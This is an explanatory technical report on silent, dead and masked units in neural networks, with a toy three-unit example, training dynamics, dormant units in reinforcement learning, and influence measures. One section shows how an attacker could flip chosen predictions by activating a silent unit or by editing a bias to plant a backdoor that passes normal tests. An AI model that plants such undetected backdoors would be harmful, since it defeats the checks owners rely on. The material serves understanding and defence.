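# Silent and non-influential units in deep neural networks, and how attackers can use them to change predictions

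## What it means for part of a network not to matter

A deep neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains many small computing elements called units, or artificial neurons. In many trained networks, some units have no effect on the output for the data the network normally receives. They may be inactive on all of this data, or they may be active but have their signal discarded by a later layer. Parts of the input can also have no effect, so that changing a pixel or a sensor reading leaves the output exactly the same.

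Idle parts waste capacity, and engineers delete them to make networks smaller. They also raise a security concern, because tests on normal data cannot check a unit that does nothing on that data. An attacker may be able to find an input that switches the unit on, or may change its weights without affecting any test result. How much the attacker gains depends on what "does nothing" means, and researchers use several definitions.

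### Units and activation functions

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The sum is the unit's pre-activation, usually written z. An activation function converts z into the activation, the number that goes to the next layer.

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the simplest common activation function:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

ReLU passes positive values through unchanged and sets everything else to zero. Pre-activations of −0.01 and −300 therefore both become zero, and no later layer can recover the difference from that unit's output. According to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), ReLU and its variants remain dominant in convolutional networks, the standard design for images, largely because they set so many activations to zero.

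The older sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps every z to a value between 0 and 1 and is nearly flat at both ends, where a unit is called saturated. At z = 10 the sigmoid gives 0.99995, and raising z to 20 adds less than 0.00005. Such a unit barely responds to changes in z, but it is not silent, because it still adds a nearly constant amount to the next layer's input. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point about tanh, a similar function with range −1 to 1, and notes that the field has no common definition of a saturated unit.

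Language models mostly use smooth relatives of ReLU. GELU multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and SiLU (also known as Swish) multiplies z by the sigmoid of z. At z = −5, SiLU gives about −0.03 and GELU about −0.0000014, both small but nonzero. SwiGLU, the most widely adopted arrangement in current language models, computes two weighted sums, passes one through SiLU and multiplies the result by the other. *Prox* (2026) finds it in Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral, among others.

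The number of exact zeros depends heavily on the activation function. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, 94.8% of activations were exactly zero with ReLU and 0.0002% with SiLU. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) points out that models with functions like SiLU are still effectively sparse, because many of their activations are too small to matter much. The cutoff for "too small" also depends on the function, so *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) used a separate criterion for each family: output near zero for ReLU, near −1 or 1 for tanh, and low relative to the rest of the batch for Swish.

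### A network with three units

The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and the system accepts any value from 0 to 1 for each. In normal data, however, x2 never exceeds 0.2. One can think of x2 as a sensor that reads low in ordinary use. The units are:

- h1 = max(0, x1)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − 0.5)
- h3 = max(0, −x1 − x2 − 1)

The output is a score:

score = h1 − 4·h2 + h3 − 0.5

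If the score is positive the prediction is class A, and otherwise it is class B.

| Unit | Pre-activation on normal data | Pre-activation on all permitted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| h2 | −0.5 to −0.3 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| h3 | −2.2 to −1 | −3 to −1 |

On normal data, h2 and h3 both output zero, so recording their activations on such data would not distinguish them. Outside normal data, any x2 above 0.5 switches h2 on, but no input the system accepts can switch h3 on, because its pre-activation is highest when both inputs are zero, and even then it is only −1.

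### Silence is relative to a set of inputs

To call a unit idle, one has to name the inputs over which one is judging it. These inputs are the reference distribution: the training data, say, or a month of normal traffic. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, study how to copy a network by querying it, and they build the reference distribution into their definition. They fix a distribution and a small number ε, and ask whether the activation probability is at most ε:

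Pr(h(x) > 0) ≤ ε, for x from the reference distribution

A ReLU unit that meets this condition is a silent unit. For GELU and SiLU, the condition uses "further from zero than a stated threshold" instead of "above zero". The opposite condition, Pr(h(x) = 0) ≤ ε, defines a persistent unit, which is active on almost every input. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so a persistent unit behaves as a linear unit on that data. In the example, h1 is persistent, provided x1 is rarely exactly zero, while h2 and h3 are silent on normal data even with ε = 0. If the inputs are instead drawn uniformly from the whole permitted square, h2 is active half the time, even though the weights are the same. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, likewise identifies inactive and always active units only on a given sample.

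In practice, whether a unit is silent often depends on the data. In one layer of the image classifiers studied in *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026), 51% to 79% of the units never activated for some classes of image but did for others.

Counting how often a unit activates on a sample of inputs cannot show that it never will. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the OPT family of language models and looked for units that never activated. They noted that a unit on their list might be unable to activate at all, or might respond to a pattern too rare to appear in their data. That is the difference between h3 and h2. As a rule of thumb, if a unit stays off on N independent inputs, one can be 95% confident that its true activation rate is below about 3/N. This bound is reassuring about accidental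 activation, but much less so about attackers, because they do not pick their inputs at random.

A firmer answer requires a proof that covers every permitted input. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) uses mixed-integer linear programming, an optimization method that can represent each ReLU's on or off state as a variable, to bound the largest pre-activation a unit can reach over a bounded set of inputs. The solver need not find the exact maximum, since any upper bound below zero is enough. A unit with such a bound is "stably inactive", and deleting it leaves the output unchanged on the whole set. In the example, h3 is stably inactive because its maximum is −1, but h2 is not, because its maximum is 0.5.

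### Dead, masked and non-influential units

A dead unit is a silent unit that receives no gradient from any training input. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a small change in that weight. Take a ReLU unit with inputs x_i, pre-activation z and outgoing weight v, in a network with one hidden layer. The gradient of the output is

- v · r′(z) · x_i for each incoming weight,
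- v · r′(z) for the bias,
- r(z) for the outgoing weight,

where r is ReLU and r′ is its slope: 1 for positive z, 0 for negative z. If z is negative on all the training data, every one of these terms is zero. *Fisher Simplicity in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks and Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) proves the result for a unit with n inputs, where all n + 2 parameters lose their gradient together. A dead unit also stops the gradient that would have flowed back through it to earlier layers, as *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025) notes. How units get into this state is a matter of initialization and training.

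If the example network trains only on normal data, h2 is as dead as h3. "Dead" describes a unit's behavior during training, so a dead unit can still switch on when an unusual input arrives. Conversely, a silent SiLU unit is not necessarily dead, because it usually receives a small gradient.

Some units are active but don't affect the network's output because a later layer blocks or cancels their signal. These units are masked. If the example had a fourth unit, h4 = max(0, x2), connected only to a second-layer unit max(0, h4 − 3), then h4 would be masked. Since h4 never exceeds 1, the second-layer unit would always output zero.

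The broadest category is the non-influential unit. Ablating a unit means setting it to zero or another fixed value and measuring how the output changes. If the change stays below a stated tolerance on the reference distribution, the unit is non-influential there, whatever the reason. The category includes masked units and, except on the rare inputs that ε allows, silent ReLU units. Ablating h2 doesn't change the score on any normal input, but it changes the score by as much as 2 points within the permitted square. Scores on normal data never exceed 0.5.

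These terms vary across the literature. Ito et al. and Voita et al. use "dead" for what this report calls a silent unit. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "silent" only for units with zero activation and zero gradient, which is close to what this report calls "dead". Reinforcement learning researchers also describe units as dormant when their average activation, divided by the layer's average, falls below a threshold τ.

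### Linear regions

The same facts have a geometric side. For a given input, write 1 for each active unit and 0 for each inactive one. The resulting list is the activation pattern, and all the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. The name fits because once the pattern is fixed, the network does nothing but multiply and add. With one hidden layer,

score = W2 · D · W1 · x + constant

where W1 and W2 hold the weights of the two layers and D is a diagonal matrix with the activation pattern along its diagonal. Each zero in D wipes out everything its unit would have contributed.

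In the example, when x1 is above 0 and x2 is at most 0.5, only h1 is active. D keeps only the first unit, so the product W2 · D · W1 is (1, 0). The score is x1 − 0.5, and the coefficient on x2 is exactly zero. When x2 is above 0.5, the second unit is also active, and the score becomes x1 − 4·x2 + 1.5.

Gaines and Bi (2026) explain in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that these regions are polyhedra that fill the input space, and that the function bends only where two of them meet. Crossing a shared face switches exactly one unit on or off. They also prove that a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of inputs, however wide or deep the network is. For a network that takes 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, that average is at most 1,568.

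Listing and inspecting every region is not a feasible way to make a large network safe. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, show that even counting the regions exactly is intractable in general for networks with a single hidden layer. They also find six definitions of "linear region" in use that do not agree. They call the kind defined above, based on activation patterns, an activation region.

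### Why a constant output is not a flip

For the input (0.9, 0.1), h1 is 0.9 and the other two units are zero, so the score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the prediction is class A. If x2 rises to 0.4, the pre-activation of h2 is −0.1, so the unit stays off and the score is still 0.4. The same holds for every x2 from 0 to 0.5. These inputs produce identical activations, so they belong to one collision set.

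An attacker who only changes x2 between 0 and 0.5 gets class A every time, because the score stays constant over that range and the predicted class flips only when the score changes sign. This insensitivity is therefore not a vulnerability by itself.

Suppose the network classifies an input x correctly. If another input x′ produces the same output and has the same true class, and nobody has changed the weights, then the network classifies x′ correctly too. To get a wrong answer, an attacker has to break one of these conditions.

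The attacker can move x2 out of the range where the output is constant. At x2 = 0.7, h2 switches on and the prediction becomes class B. If the true class is still A, the altered input is a perturbation-based adversarial example. Lowering x1 below 0.5 would also change the prediction, but it would do so through h1, which was already active, without involving any silent units.

The attacker can also stay on the stretch and change the correct answer. Suppose that a reading of x2 above 0.3 signals a fault, which makes B the correct answer, and that no training example contained such a reading. At (0.9, 0.4) the correct answer is now B, but the score is still 0.4, so the prediction stays the same and is wrong. This is called an invariance-based adversarial example.

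The attacker can instead edit the weights, for example by changing the bias of h2 from −0.5 to −0.25. On normal data x2 is at most 0.2, so h2 stays at zero and every score is unchanged. At (0.9, 0.4), h2 is now 0.15, so the score is 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the prediction is class B. Hidden behaviour that an attacker places in a model is called a backdoor, and the input feature that activates it is called its trigger, which in this example is a raised x2.

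These routes require different kinds of access. Someone who can send inputs can try ones outside the constant stretch. Changing the truth requires control over what the input describes, and editing the model requires write access.

In each case the attacker chooses which prediction goes wrong, which is a more precise aim than lowering accuracy. Forcing h1 to zero, for example, makes every normal score −0.5 and every prediction B. If half of the normal inputs belong to class A, accuracy falls to 50% at best, and the owner will notice at the first test. With the edited h2, the network classifies every input in that same test correctly. An experiment in which an attacker ruins a network's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the attacker could have flipped one chosen prediction and left the rest unchanged.

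### The phrase "blind spots"

People often call all of this "blind spots", a phrase with an older and wider use. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wrote that deep networks have "intrinsic blind spots", meaning adversarial inputs in general. For an image x and a wrong label of their choosing, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label, while keeping the pixel values of x + r between 0 and 1.

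They found such changes for every sample they tried on every network they studied. For AlexNet, an image classifier, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, too small to see, and the network classified pictures of quite different things as ostriches. A handwritten-digit classifier with a test error of 1.64% misclassified every training image after an average distortion of 0.058. When random noise made digits hardly readable, about half were still classified correctly.

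A blind spot in this sense is a place where the prediction changes far too much in response to a tiny change in the input. The narrower sense, which concerns silent units, is nearly the opposite, because the input can change considerably without affecting the output. The two overlap when an attacker changes an input enough to switch on a silent unit, as at x2 = 0.7. There is little reason to think that this explains adversarial examples in general, since three of the classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues fooled were linear models with no hidden units to fall silent.

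## How units fall silent at initialization and during training

In the three-unit example, h2 and h3 were silent by construction. In a real network, a unit falls silent either because of its random initial weights or because of training. Training is the easier case to follow, since a single bad update can silence a unit.

### One update that switches a unit off

Training measures the network's error with a number called the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. Take a ReLU unit with one input x, weight w and bias b, so that z = w·x + b. Write g for the upstream gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the activation changes. The chain rule gives

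- gradient for w = g · r′(z) · x
- gradient for b = g · r′(z)

The update multiplies each gradient by a learning rate η and subtracts the result from the parameter. Both gradients contain r′(z), the slope of ReLU, which is zero when z is negative. A unit whose z is negative on every training input therefore gets no update, however large g is.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, w is 0.5 and b is 0.1. The unit is then active on every input. An example arrives with x = 1 and an upstream gradient of 2, and the learning rate is 1. Since z is 0.6, the slope is 1 and both gradients equal 2:

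- new w = 0.5 − 1 · 2 = −1.5
- new b = 0.1 − 1 · 2 = −1.9

The pre-activation is now −1.5x − 1.9, which falls from −1.9 at x = 0 to −3.4 at x = 1. The unit is off on every permitted input, and its own gradient can't turn it back on.

A smaller step would have kept the unit active. With learning rate η, the pre-activation at x = 1 becomes 0.6 − 4η, so the unit stays active there for any rate below 0.15. At η = 0.1, its weight becomes 0.3 and its bias −0.1, and it is active for x above one third. Practical learning rates are usually far below 1, but a large error can make g, and therefore the update, large. An attacker who controls the training data can cause such updates deliberately.

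Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, carries a fraction of each step over into the next, so it can keep lowering a unit's parameters after the unit dies. If the fraction is 0.9, the steps after the one that kills the unit lower each parameter by another 18 in total, even though every new gradient is zero, and the weight settles at −19.5. *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020) studies this setting and links the risk of dying to the scale of the values the network is learning to predict.

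Slow drift can silence units just as one large step can. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) studies networks trained on purely random labels. In networks whose units had biases, the biases drifted so far down that all the ReLU units stopped firing on almost all inputs.

There is also evidence that units in large models don't die by accident. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) found that very few units in a language model switched off during the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest, and that the number rose sharply afterwards. This suggests that oversized steps were not the main cause, since they should have killed most of the units early. *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) reports that units in transformers switched off in stages, at about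 the times when the loss spiked. Neither the spikes nor the staged deaths appeared with plain gradient descent plus momentum, which suggests that the optimizer matters as well as the data.

### Revival through earlier layers

A dead unit's own weights are stuck, but its inputs may still change. In a deep network, x is the output of earlier layers, which keep learning through the units that are still active.

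A unit with weight 0.5 and bias −0.6 is dead while its input stays between 0 and 1, because z never exceeds −0.1. If the earlier layer changes so that its output reaches 2, z reaches 0.4 and the unit starts to learn again. The unit from the worked example is harder to revive because its weight and bias are both negative. If its input comes from another ReLU layer, whose outputs are never negative, no change in that layer can revive it. If its input can be negative, any value below about −1.27 will activate it.

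Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, distinguish tentatively dead units from permanently dead ones, and call a network trainable if it has few enough permanently dead units for its task. A dead unit in the first hidden layer is unlikely to recover because it has no trainable layer below it to change its inputs.

How often units revive seems to depend on the network and the optimizer. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) tracked dead units in ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, over 99% of the units that died never revived. With gradient descent plus momentum, about 75% of them were still dead when training finished. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* reports that training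 can revive dead units in transformers, and that the likely reason is the embedding and attention layers beneath them. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) argues that ReLU units rarely stay dead for a whole training run, but it illustrates this with a toy model that has two parameters, so the ResNet measurements deserve more weight.

Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break another model's activations into separate features. They offer a cleaner test because the other model is normally fixed, so no layer beneath them is learning. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), features stuck below the ReLU threshold revived only as a bias term changed, and never revived when the researchers froze it. Even when the bias could change, recovery was slow, and some features were still dead at the end of training.

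### Networks that are dead before training starts

Random initialization can silence a whole layer before the first update. This can happen in a network with H hidden layers of N ReLU units each that receives one fixed, nonzero input. Every weight is drawn independently from a continuous distribution symmetric around zero, and all biases are zero.

For each unit in the first layer, z is a weighted sum of the input. Flipping the signs of all the unit's weights gives an equally likely draw and flips the sign of z, so z is negative with probability 1/2. The units are independent, so the whole layer is off with probability 2^−N. In that case the next layer receives only zeros and, with no biases, so does every layer after it. Otherwise the next layer receives a nonzero input and the same argument applies again. The signal gets through all H layers with probability (1 − 2^−N)^H, so the chance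 that it dies somewhere is

P(dead) = 1 − (1 − 2^−N)^H

For width 4 and 10 hidden layers, this is 1 − (15/16)^10, or about 48%. For width 256 and the same depth, it is about 9 × 10^−77.

*Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (Lu, Karniadakis and Su, 2018) proves that the formula is exact for a single input. With random biases, units after a dead layer could switch on, but their values would be constant, so the network's output would still not depend on the input.

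A network is "born dead" when its output is constant over all its training data, which is a stronger condition. If every first-layer unit is negative for some input x, then every one is positive for −x, so a layer that blocks one input may pass another. The formula is therefore only an upper bound on the chance that a network is born dead, and Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019) state it as such in a theorem in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*. Rister and Rubin (2020) give a lower bound in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*. For width 4, 10 hidden layers and zero biases, the lower bound is 0.014%, far below the upper bound of 48%, but they also argue that the true value approaches the upper bound as networks grow deeper and wider together.

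Lu and colleagues estimated the probability from a million random networks per setting, each taking one number as input. They count the output layer in the depth, so their 10-layer network has nine hidden layers.

| Layers | Width | Upper bound from the formula | Simulation by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 92% | about 88% |
| 10 | 3 | 70% | about 60% |
| 10 | 5 | 25% | above 10% |
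| 10 | 10 | 0.9% | below 1% |
| 20 | 4 | 71% | about 63% |

They also trained such networks to learn |x|, which a network with one hidden layer of two units represents exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They used 10 layers of width 2 and repeated the training 1,000 times with He initialization, a standard method that draws weights from a normal distribution centred on zero. The network collapsed to a constant in 93.6% of runs and learned the target in only 2.2%. About 88% of the networks would have been dead from the start, so roughly 5.6% died during training. A collapsed network still learns, but only the bias of its output layer, which has no ReLU. With squared error loss, this bias settles at the average of the target values.

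Lu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed width, the chance that a network is born dead approaches 1 as depth increases. However, they estimate that log2(L/δ) units per layer are enough to keep this chance below δ in a network with L layers, so a 100-layer network needs only 14 units per layer to stay below 1%. Ordinary networks are far wider than that, so being born dead is a problem for unusually narrow networks and explains few of the silent units found in large trained models.

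### Saturated and nearly silent units

Sigmoid and tanh units can also stop learning, but without going silent. The slope of the sigmoid σ is σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)), which peaks at 0.25 and falls to about 0.000045 at z = 10. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), which is 1 at z = 0 and about 0.0002 at z = 5. A saturated unit still receives a gradient, but the small slope shrinks it to almost nothing.

The effect compounds with depth because the gradient for an early layer is multiplied by one activation slope for every layer above it. Ten sigmoid slopes multiply to at most 0.25^10, or about one millionth. ReLU avoids this when units are active because its slope is then exactly 1, but its slope is exactly 0 when they are inactive.

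GELU and SiLU fall in between. Apart from floating-point rounding, they output exactly zero only at z = 0. At z = −5 the slope of SiLU is about −0.027 and that of GELU about −0.000007, so a unit with z far below zero hardly affects the output and hardly learns. SiLU falls to a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28, then climbs back toward zero as z drops further. Below that point the slope is negative, so an update that raises the activation pushes z further down. Once z is below about −2.4, the slope also flattens as z drops, which slows the unit's learning.

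Rister and Rubin call inputs with such small gradients "weak" rather than dead. They suspect that the difference hardly matters in practice, because training averages the gradient over a batch, but they did not test this. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) proposes looking at the activation function's slopes instead of the activations. For ReLU this makes no difference, since the activation is nonzero exactly when the slope is. For some other functions, the share of near-zero slopes was the more stable measure.

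### Dormant units in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards, and it is where researchers have studied the gradual loss of active units most closely. The standard reference is by Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They measured dormancy with the ratio mentioned earlier, using absolute activations averaged over a batch of data:

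score of unit i = mean |h_i| / (layer average of mean |h|)

A unit is dormant if its score is at most τ. With τ = 0, only units that output zero on the whole batch are dormant. With τ = 0.1, units whose activation is up to a tenth of the layer's average are also dormant. A dormant unit is therefore not necessarily dead, and it could still affect the output through a large outgoing weight.

In DQN, an agent that learns Atari games by predicting the future reward of each action, the share of dormant units (those with a score of zero) rose steadily during training. To find out why, the researchers trained an image classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The number of dormant units fell over time with fixed labels, but jumped each time the labels were shuffled, which happened every 20 epochs (passes through the data). DQN's training targets also change, because they include its own predictions.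 When the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded games, the number of dormant units still rose, but it fell when the targets were fixed too. Changing targets therefore seem to be the main cause, more than changing inputs.

Most dormant units stayed dormant, and deleting them during training did not hurt the agent's scores. But a network with many dormant units had trouble learning something new. When Sokar and colleagues trained such a network to imitate a stronger agent, its performance got worse over time, while a freshly initialized network kept improving.

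The proposed remedy, ReDo, checks for dormant units every 1,000 steps, using τ = 0.1 in most experiments. It gives each one new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the reset doesn't disturb the network's output. The unit is then likely to be active again, so its outgoing weights receive a gradient, and once they move away from zero, the incoming weights can learn too. On 17 Atari games, ReDo prevented the collapse that DQN otherwise suffered when it made more updates per step of play. Resetting randomly chosen units instead caused a collapse.

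Later work narrowed the claim. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) tested ReDo on BRO-net, a more advanced agent, in three tasks where it controls a simulated dog from images. Over 15 runs per method, ReDo did not restore the agent's ability to learn. The paper proposes an alternative, ReGraMa, which picks units by the size of their gradients. This fits the mechanism described above, since a unit can be active without learning, or still learn while nearly silent.

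ReSiN combines these tests, resetting a unit only if both its activation and its gradient are near zero, according to *PRIME* (2026). *PRIME* also describes work on QMIX, a method for training teams of agents. In QMIX, dormant units gather in the part of the network that combines the agents' value estimates, and they become more common as teams grow. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found rising dormancy and collapsing gradients in large, fully connected networks, but not in large networks with many connections missing, which kept learning without resets. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) criticizes ReDo and ReGraMa for treating the symptom without explaining why the ability to learn declines. The shuffled-label experiment partly answers this criticism by identifying a condition that brings on dormancy, but it doesn't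 show how dormancy develops.

### Remedies and their costs

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by a small number, often 0.01, so its slope is never zero, but the gradient it provides there is weak. Suppose the unit from the worked example, at z = −3.4, now receives an upstream gradient of −2 at x = 1 on every step, with the learning rate still at 1. Each step raises z by only 0.04, so the unit, which died in one step, takes 85 steps to recover. Sokar and colleagues tried a slope of 0.01 in DQN and found only slightly fewer dormant units. Leaky ReLU also loses the exact zeros that let a computer skip work.

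Some methods try to keep those zeros. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) describes NoisyReLU, which adds noise to negative pre-activations during training and reverts to plain ReLU afterwards. It also describes a version that outputs plain ReLU throughout but uses the slope of a smooth function when computing gradients. No unit then loses its gradient entirely, but the gradient is no longer that of the function the network computes. *N-ReLU* (2025) replaces the negative side with random noise and reports no dead units and accuracy comparable to other functions. It tests this only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that almost any method can learn.

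Better initialization makes networks less likely to be born dead. For each unit after the first layer, Lu and colleagues picked one incoming weight or the bias at random and made it positive. On the |x| task, this reduced the share of runs that collapsed from 93.6% to 40.3%. However, 18.3% of all runs now started alive and collapsed during training, which no choice of starting weights can rule out. The change made little difference in a wide, shallow MNIST network. Large positive starting biases also reduced the number of dead networks, but they can make gradients explode.

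Rister and Rubin instead suggest passing the training data through the network layer by layer and flipping the signs of a layer's parameters if it blocks more than half of the examples that reached it. At least 1 in 2^k examples then survives k layers, and in their simulations far more did. This takes about one pass over the data. Pushing the weights too far toward positive values creates the opposite problem. *A Weight Initialization Based on the Linear Product Structure for Neural Networks* (2021) acknowledges that, after many re-initializations with its own method, nearly all the weights are positive, every unit is persistent, and the network can compute only a linear function.

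Batch normalization also works during training. It subtracts the batch average from each unit's pre-activation and divides by the standard deviation, so the result is above zero for some examples unless the pre-activation is the same for the whole batch. It then applies a learned scale and shift, and a sufficiently negative shift can silence the unit again. Lu, Karniadakis and Su found that batch normalization rescued their narrow networks, while dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and weight normalization (a rescaling of the weights) did not. According to the later paper by Lu and colleagues, batch normalization adds 30% to the computation in each training step.

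Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so the signal can bypass a dead layer and still reach the rest of the network. Units can still die in networks that have these connections.

Resets can act on units that have already died, but they need tuning. Sokar and colleagues searched over the threshold and the interval, and *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also had to find ReDo's settings through parameter sweeps. A threshold above zero also erases any small contribution the reset units were making. In simulated robot control with SAC, another learning method, ReDo preserved performance but did not improve it at the usual network size.

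*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps the weight vectors in a layer roughly at right angles to one another, so it doesn't have to choose which units to revive. As active units learn, the penalty also moves the weights of dead units, which get no gradient from the task. This may revive the dead units, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### When silence does no harm

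Much of the silence in a ReLU network is useful. A unit that fires for only some inputs can specialize, and the network can skip its computation when it is off. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, found that units in layers without skip connections (paths that bypass a layer) were generally active on fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 inputs, and that activity tended to decrease in layers closer to the output. Changes proposed in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* to increase this sparsity raised it by at least 36% in relative terms at test time, on both image and text data.

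Units that are off for every input can also be harmless if the network has finished learning. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* removed dying units during training, which made the network smaller without reducing its accuracy. Such units are not harmless when a network has to keep adapting, as the imitation experiment with DQN showed.

All of these tests used data like the training data, so they show only that the silent units were unnecessary on such data. If the learning rate in the worked example had been 0.2, the unit would have ended up with weight 0.1 and bias −0.3, making it silent for every x between 0 and 1 but active for any x above 3. Its outgoing weight would have stopped changing once the unit fell silent, because the gradient for that weight is proportional to the unit's activation. If the system then accepted an input of 5, the unit would output 0.2 through a weight that training had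 stopped correcting.

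## Active units without effect, and how much of a trained network is silent

Counting units that output zero misses masked units, which are active but whose signal a later layer blocks or cancels. Any estimate of how much of a network is idle therefore depends on how influence is measured as well as on the data.

### How later layers hide an active unit

Max pooling is the simplest case. Many image classifiers use it to shrink their intermediate results. It takes the activations in a small window, often 2 × 2, and passes on only the largest. If two units in a window output 3 and 1, the result is 3. The second unit can drop to 0 or rise to 2.9 without affecting any later layer. The result changes only once the second unit exceeds 3.

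*Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for recovering a network's weights from its outputs. The method needs to detect when a unit switches on, but the unit's activation is zero at that point, so any positive activation in the same max-pooling window hides it. If the other three units in a 2 × 2 window were each active half the time, independently, all three would be off only one time in eight. Visible switches were relatively rare in the experiments, so the attack relies mostly on points where two units in a window tie for the maximum, which were more common.

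A later ReLU that is off also blocks whatever feeds it, as happened to h4 in the earlier example of a masked unit. Some second-layer units are off for every possible input, for instance those whose bias and incoming weights are all negative. With n1 units in the first layer and random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens with probability 1/2^(n1+1). Brownlowe, Cornwell and colleagues (2024), in *Stably Unactivated Neurons in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that this is the exact probability of a permanently inactive second-layer unit when n1 is at most the number of inputs, n0. If the first layer has exactly one unit more than there are inputs, the probability is

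(2^n0 + 1) / 4^(n0+1)

For two inputs and three first-layer units, this gives 5/64, or 7.8%, compared with 6.25% for the all-negative case alone. The probability is higher in later layers. But in a network with 256 first-layer units and at least as many inputs, the probability for a second-layer unit is 2^−257, so random initialization rarely causes permanent blocking there.

In the SwiGLU units of current language models, a gate can block the signal. A unit's activation is SiLU(g) · u, where g and u are weighted sums of its inputs and g controls the gate. If u is 5 and g is −10, the activation is about −0.002, so the gate is effectively closed. If g is −1, the activation is −1.34. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) draw attention to these slightly negative gate values in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, because they let the signal through with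 its sign reversed. The unit is also silent when u is 0, whatever the value of g.

An active unit may also have outgoing weights close to zero. A unit with an activation of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.001 adds only 0.01 to the next layer's input. Finally, other units can make an active unit irrelevant. If two units always have the same activation and their outgoing weights are 2 and −2, their contributions cancel exactly. When two units carry the same signal, one of them may be redundant.

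### Measuring influence

Activation frequency is the measure that requires the least computation. It is the share of inputs from the reference distribution on which a unit's activation is above zero, or above some threshold. A single pass over the data gives the frequency for every unit. But it doesn't measure what happens after the activation, so a unit that max pooling never selects can score 100%. A unit that fires on one input in 10,000 scores almost zero, even if it determines the prediction on that input.

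Another option is to average the size of the unit's output. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), a study of deleting units from language models, averages the absolute value of each SwiGLU activation over the tokens in a prompt. Gated activations can have either sign, so without the absolute value, a unit that outputs 4 on half the tokens and −4 on the other half would average zero. This measure still overrates the unit with activation 10 and outgoing weight 0.001, but multiplying by the size of the outgoing weights corrects that. Even the corrected measure can overrate a unit whose output is constant. If a unit outputs 5 on every input, one can delete it and add 5 times its outgoing weights to the next layer's biases without changing the network's output.

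The gradient of the output with respect to a unit's activation h measures the effect of a small change in h. Multiplying it by h gives an estimate of what ablation would do:

f(h) − f(0) ≈ h · f′(h)

The estimate is exact if the output f is a straight line between 0 and h, but it can fail badly if f bends. Suppose the next layer computes

cap(s) = s − max(0, s − 1)

For s of zero or more, the output equals s up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. If s comes from a single unit with activation 2, the slope is zero, so the slope-based estimate of the unit's effect is also zero, but ablating the unit lowers the output from 1 to 0.

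This gradient differs from the weight gradients, which vanish in a dead unit. In the three-unit example, the gradient of the score with respect to h2 is −4 even while h2 is silent, because raising its activation would lower the score. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives zero, which correctly predicts that ablating h2 has no effect on normal data but hides the fact that activating h2 would change the score.

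Ablating one unit at a time avoids the approximation, but a layer of 10,000 units then needs 10,000 passes over the data, one for each unit. The result also depends on the replacement value. The unit that always outputs 5 appears to have a large influence when it is set to zero, but none when it is set to its average.

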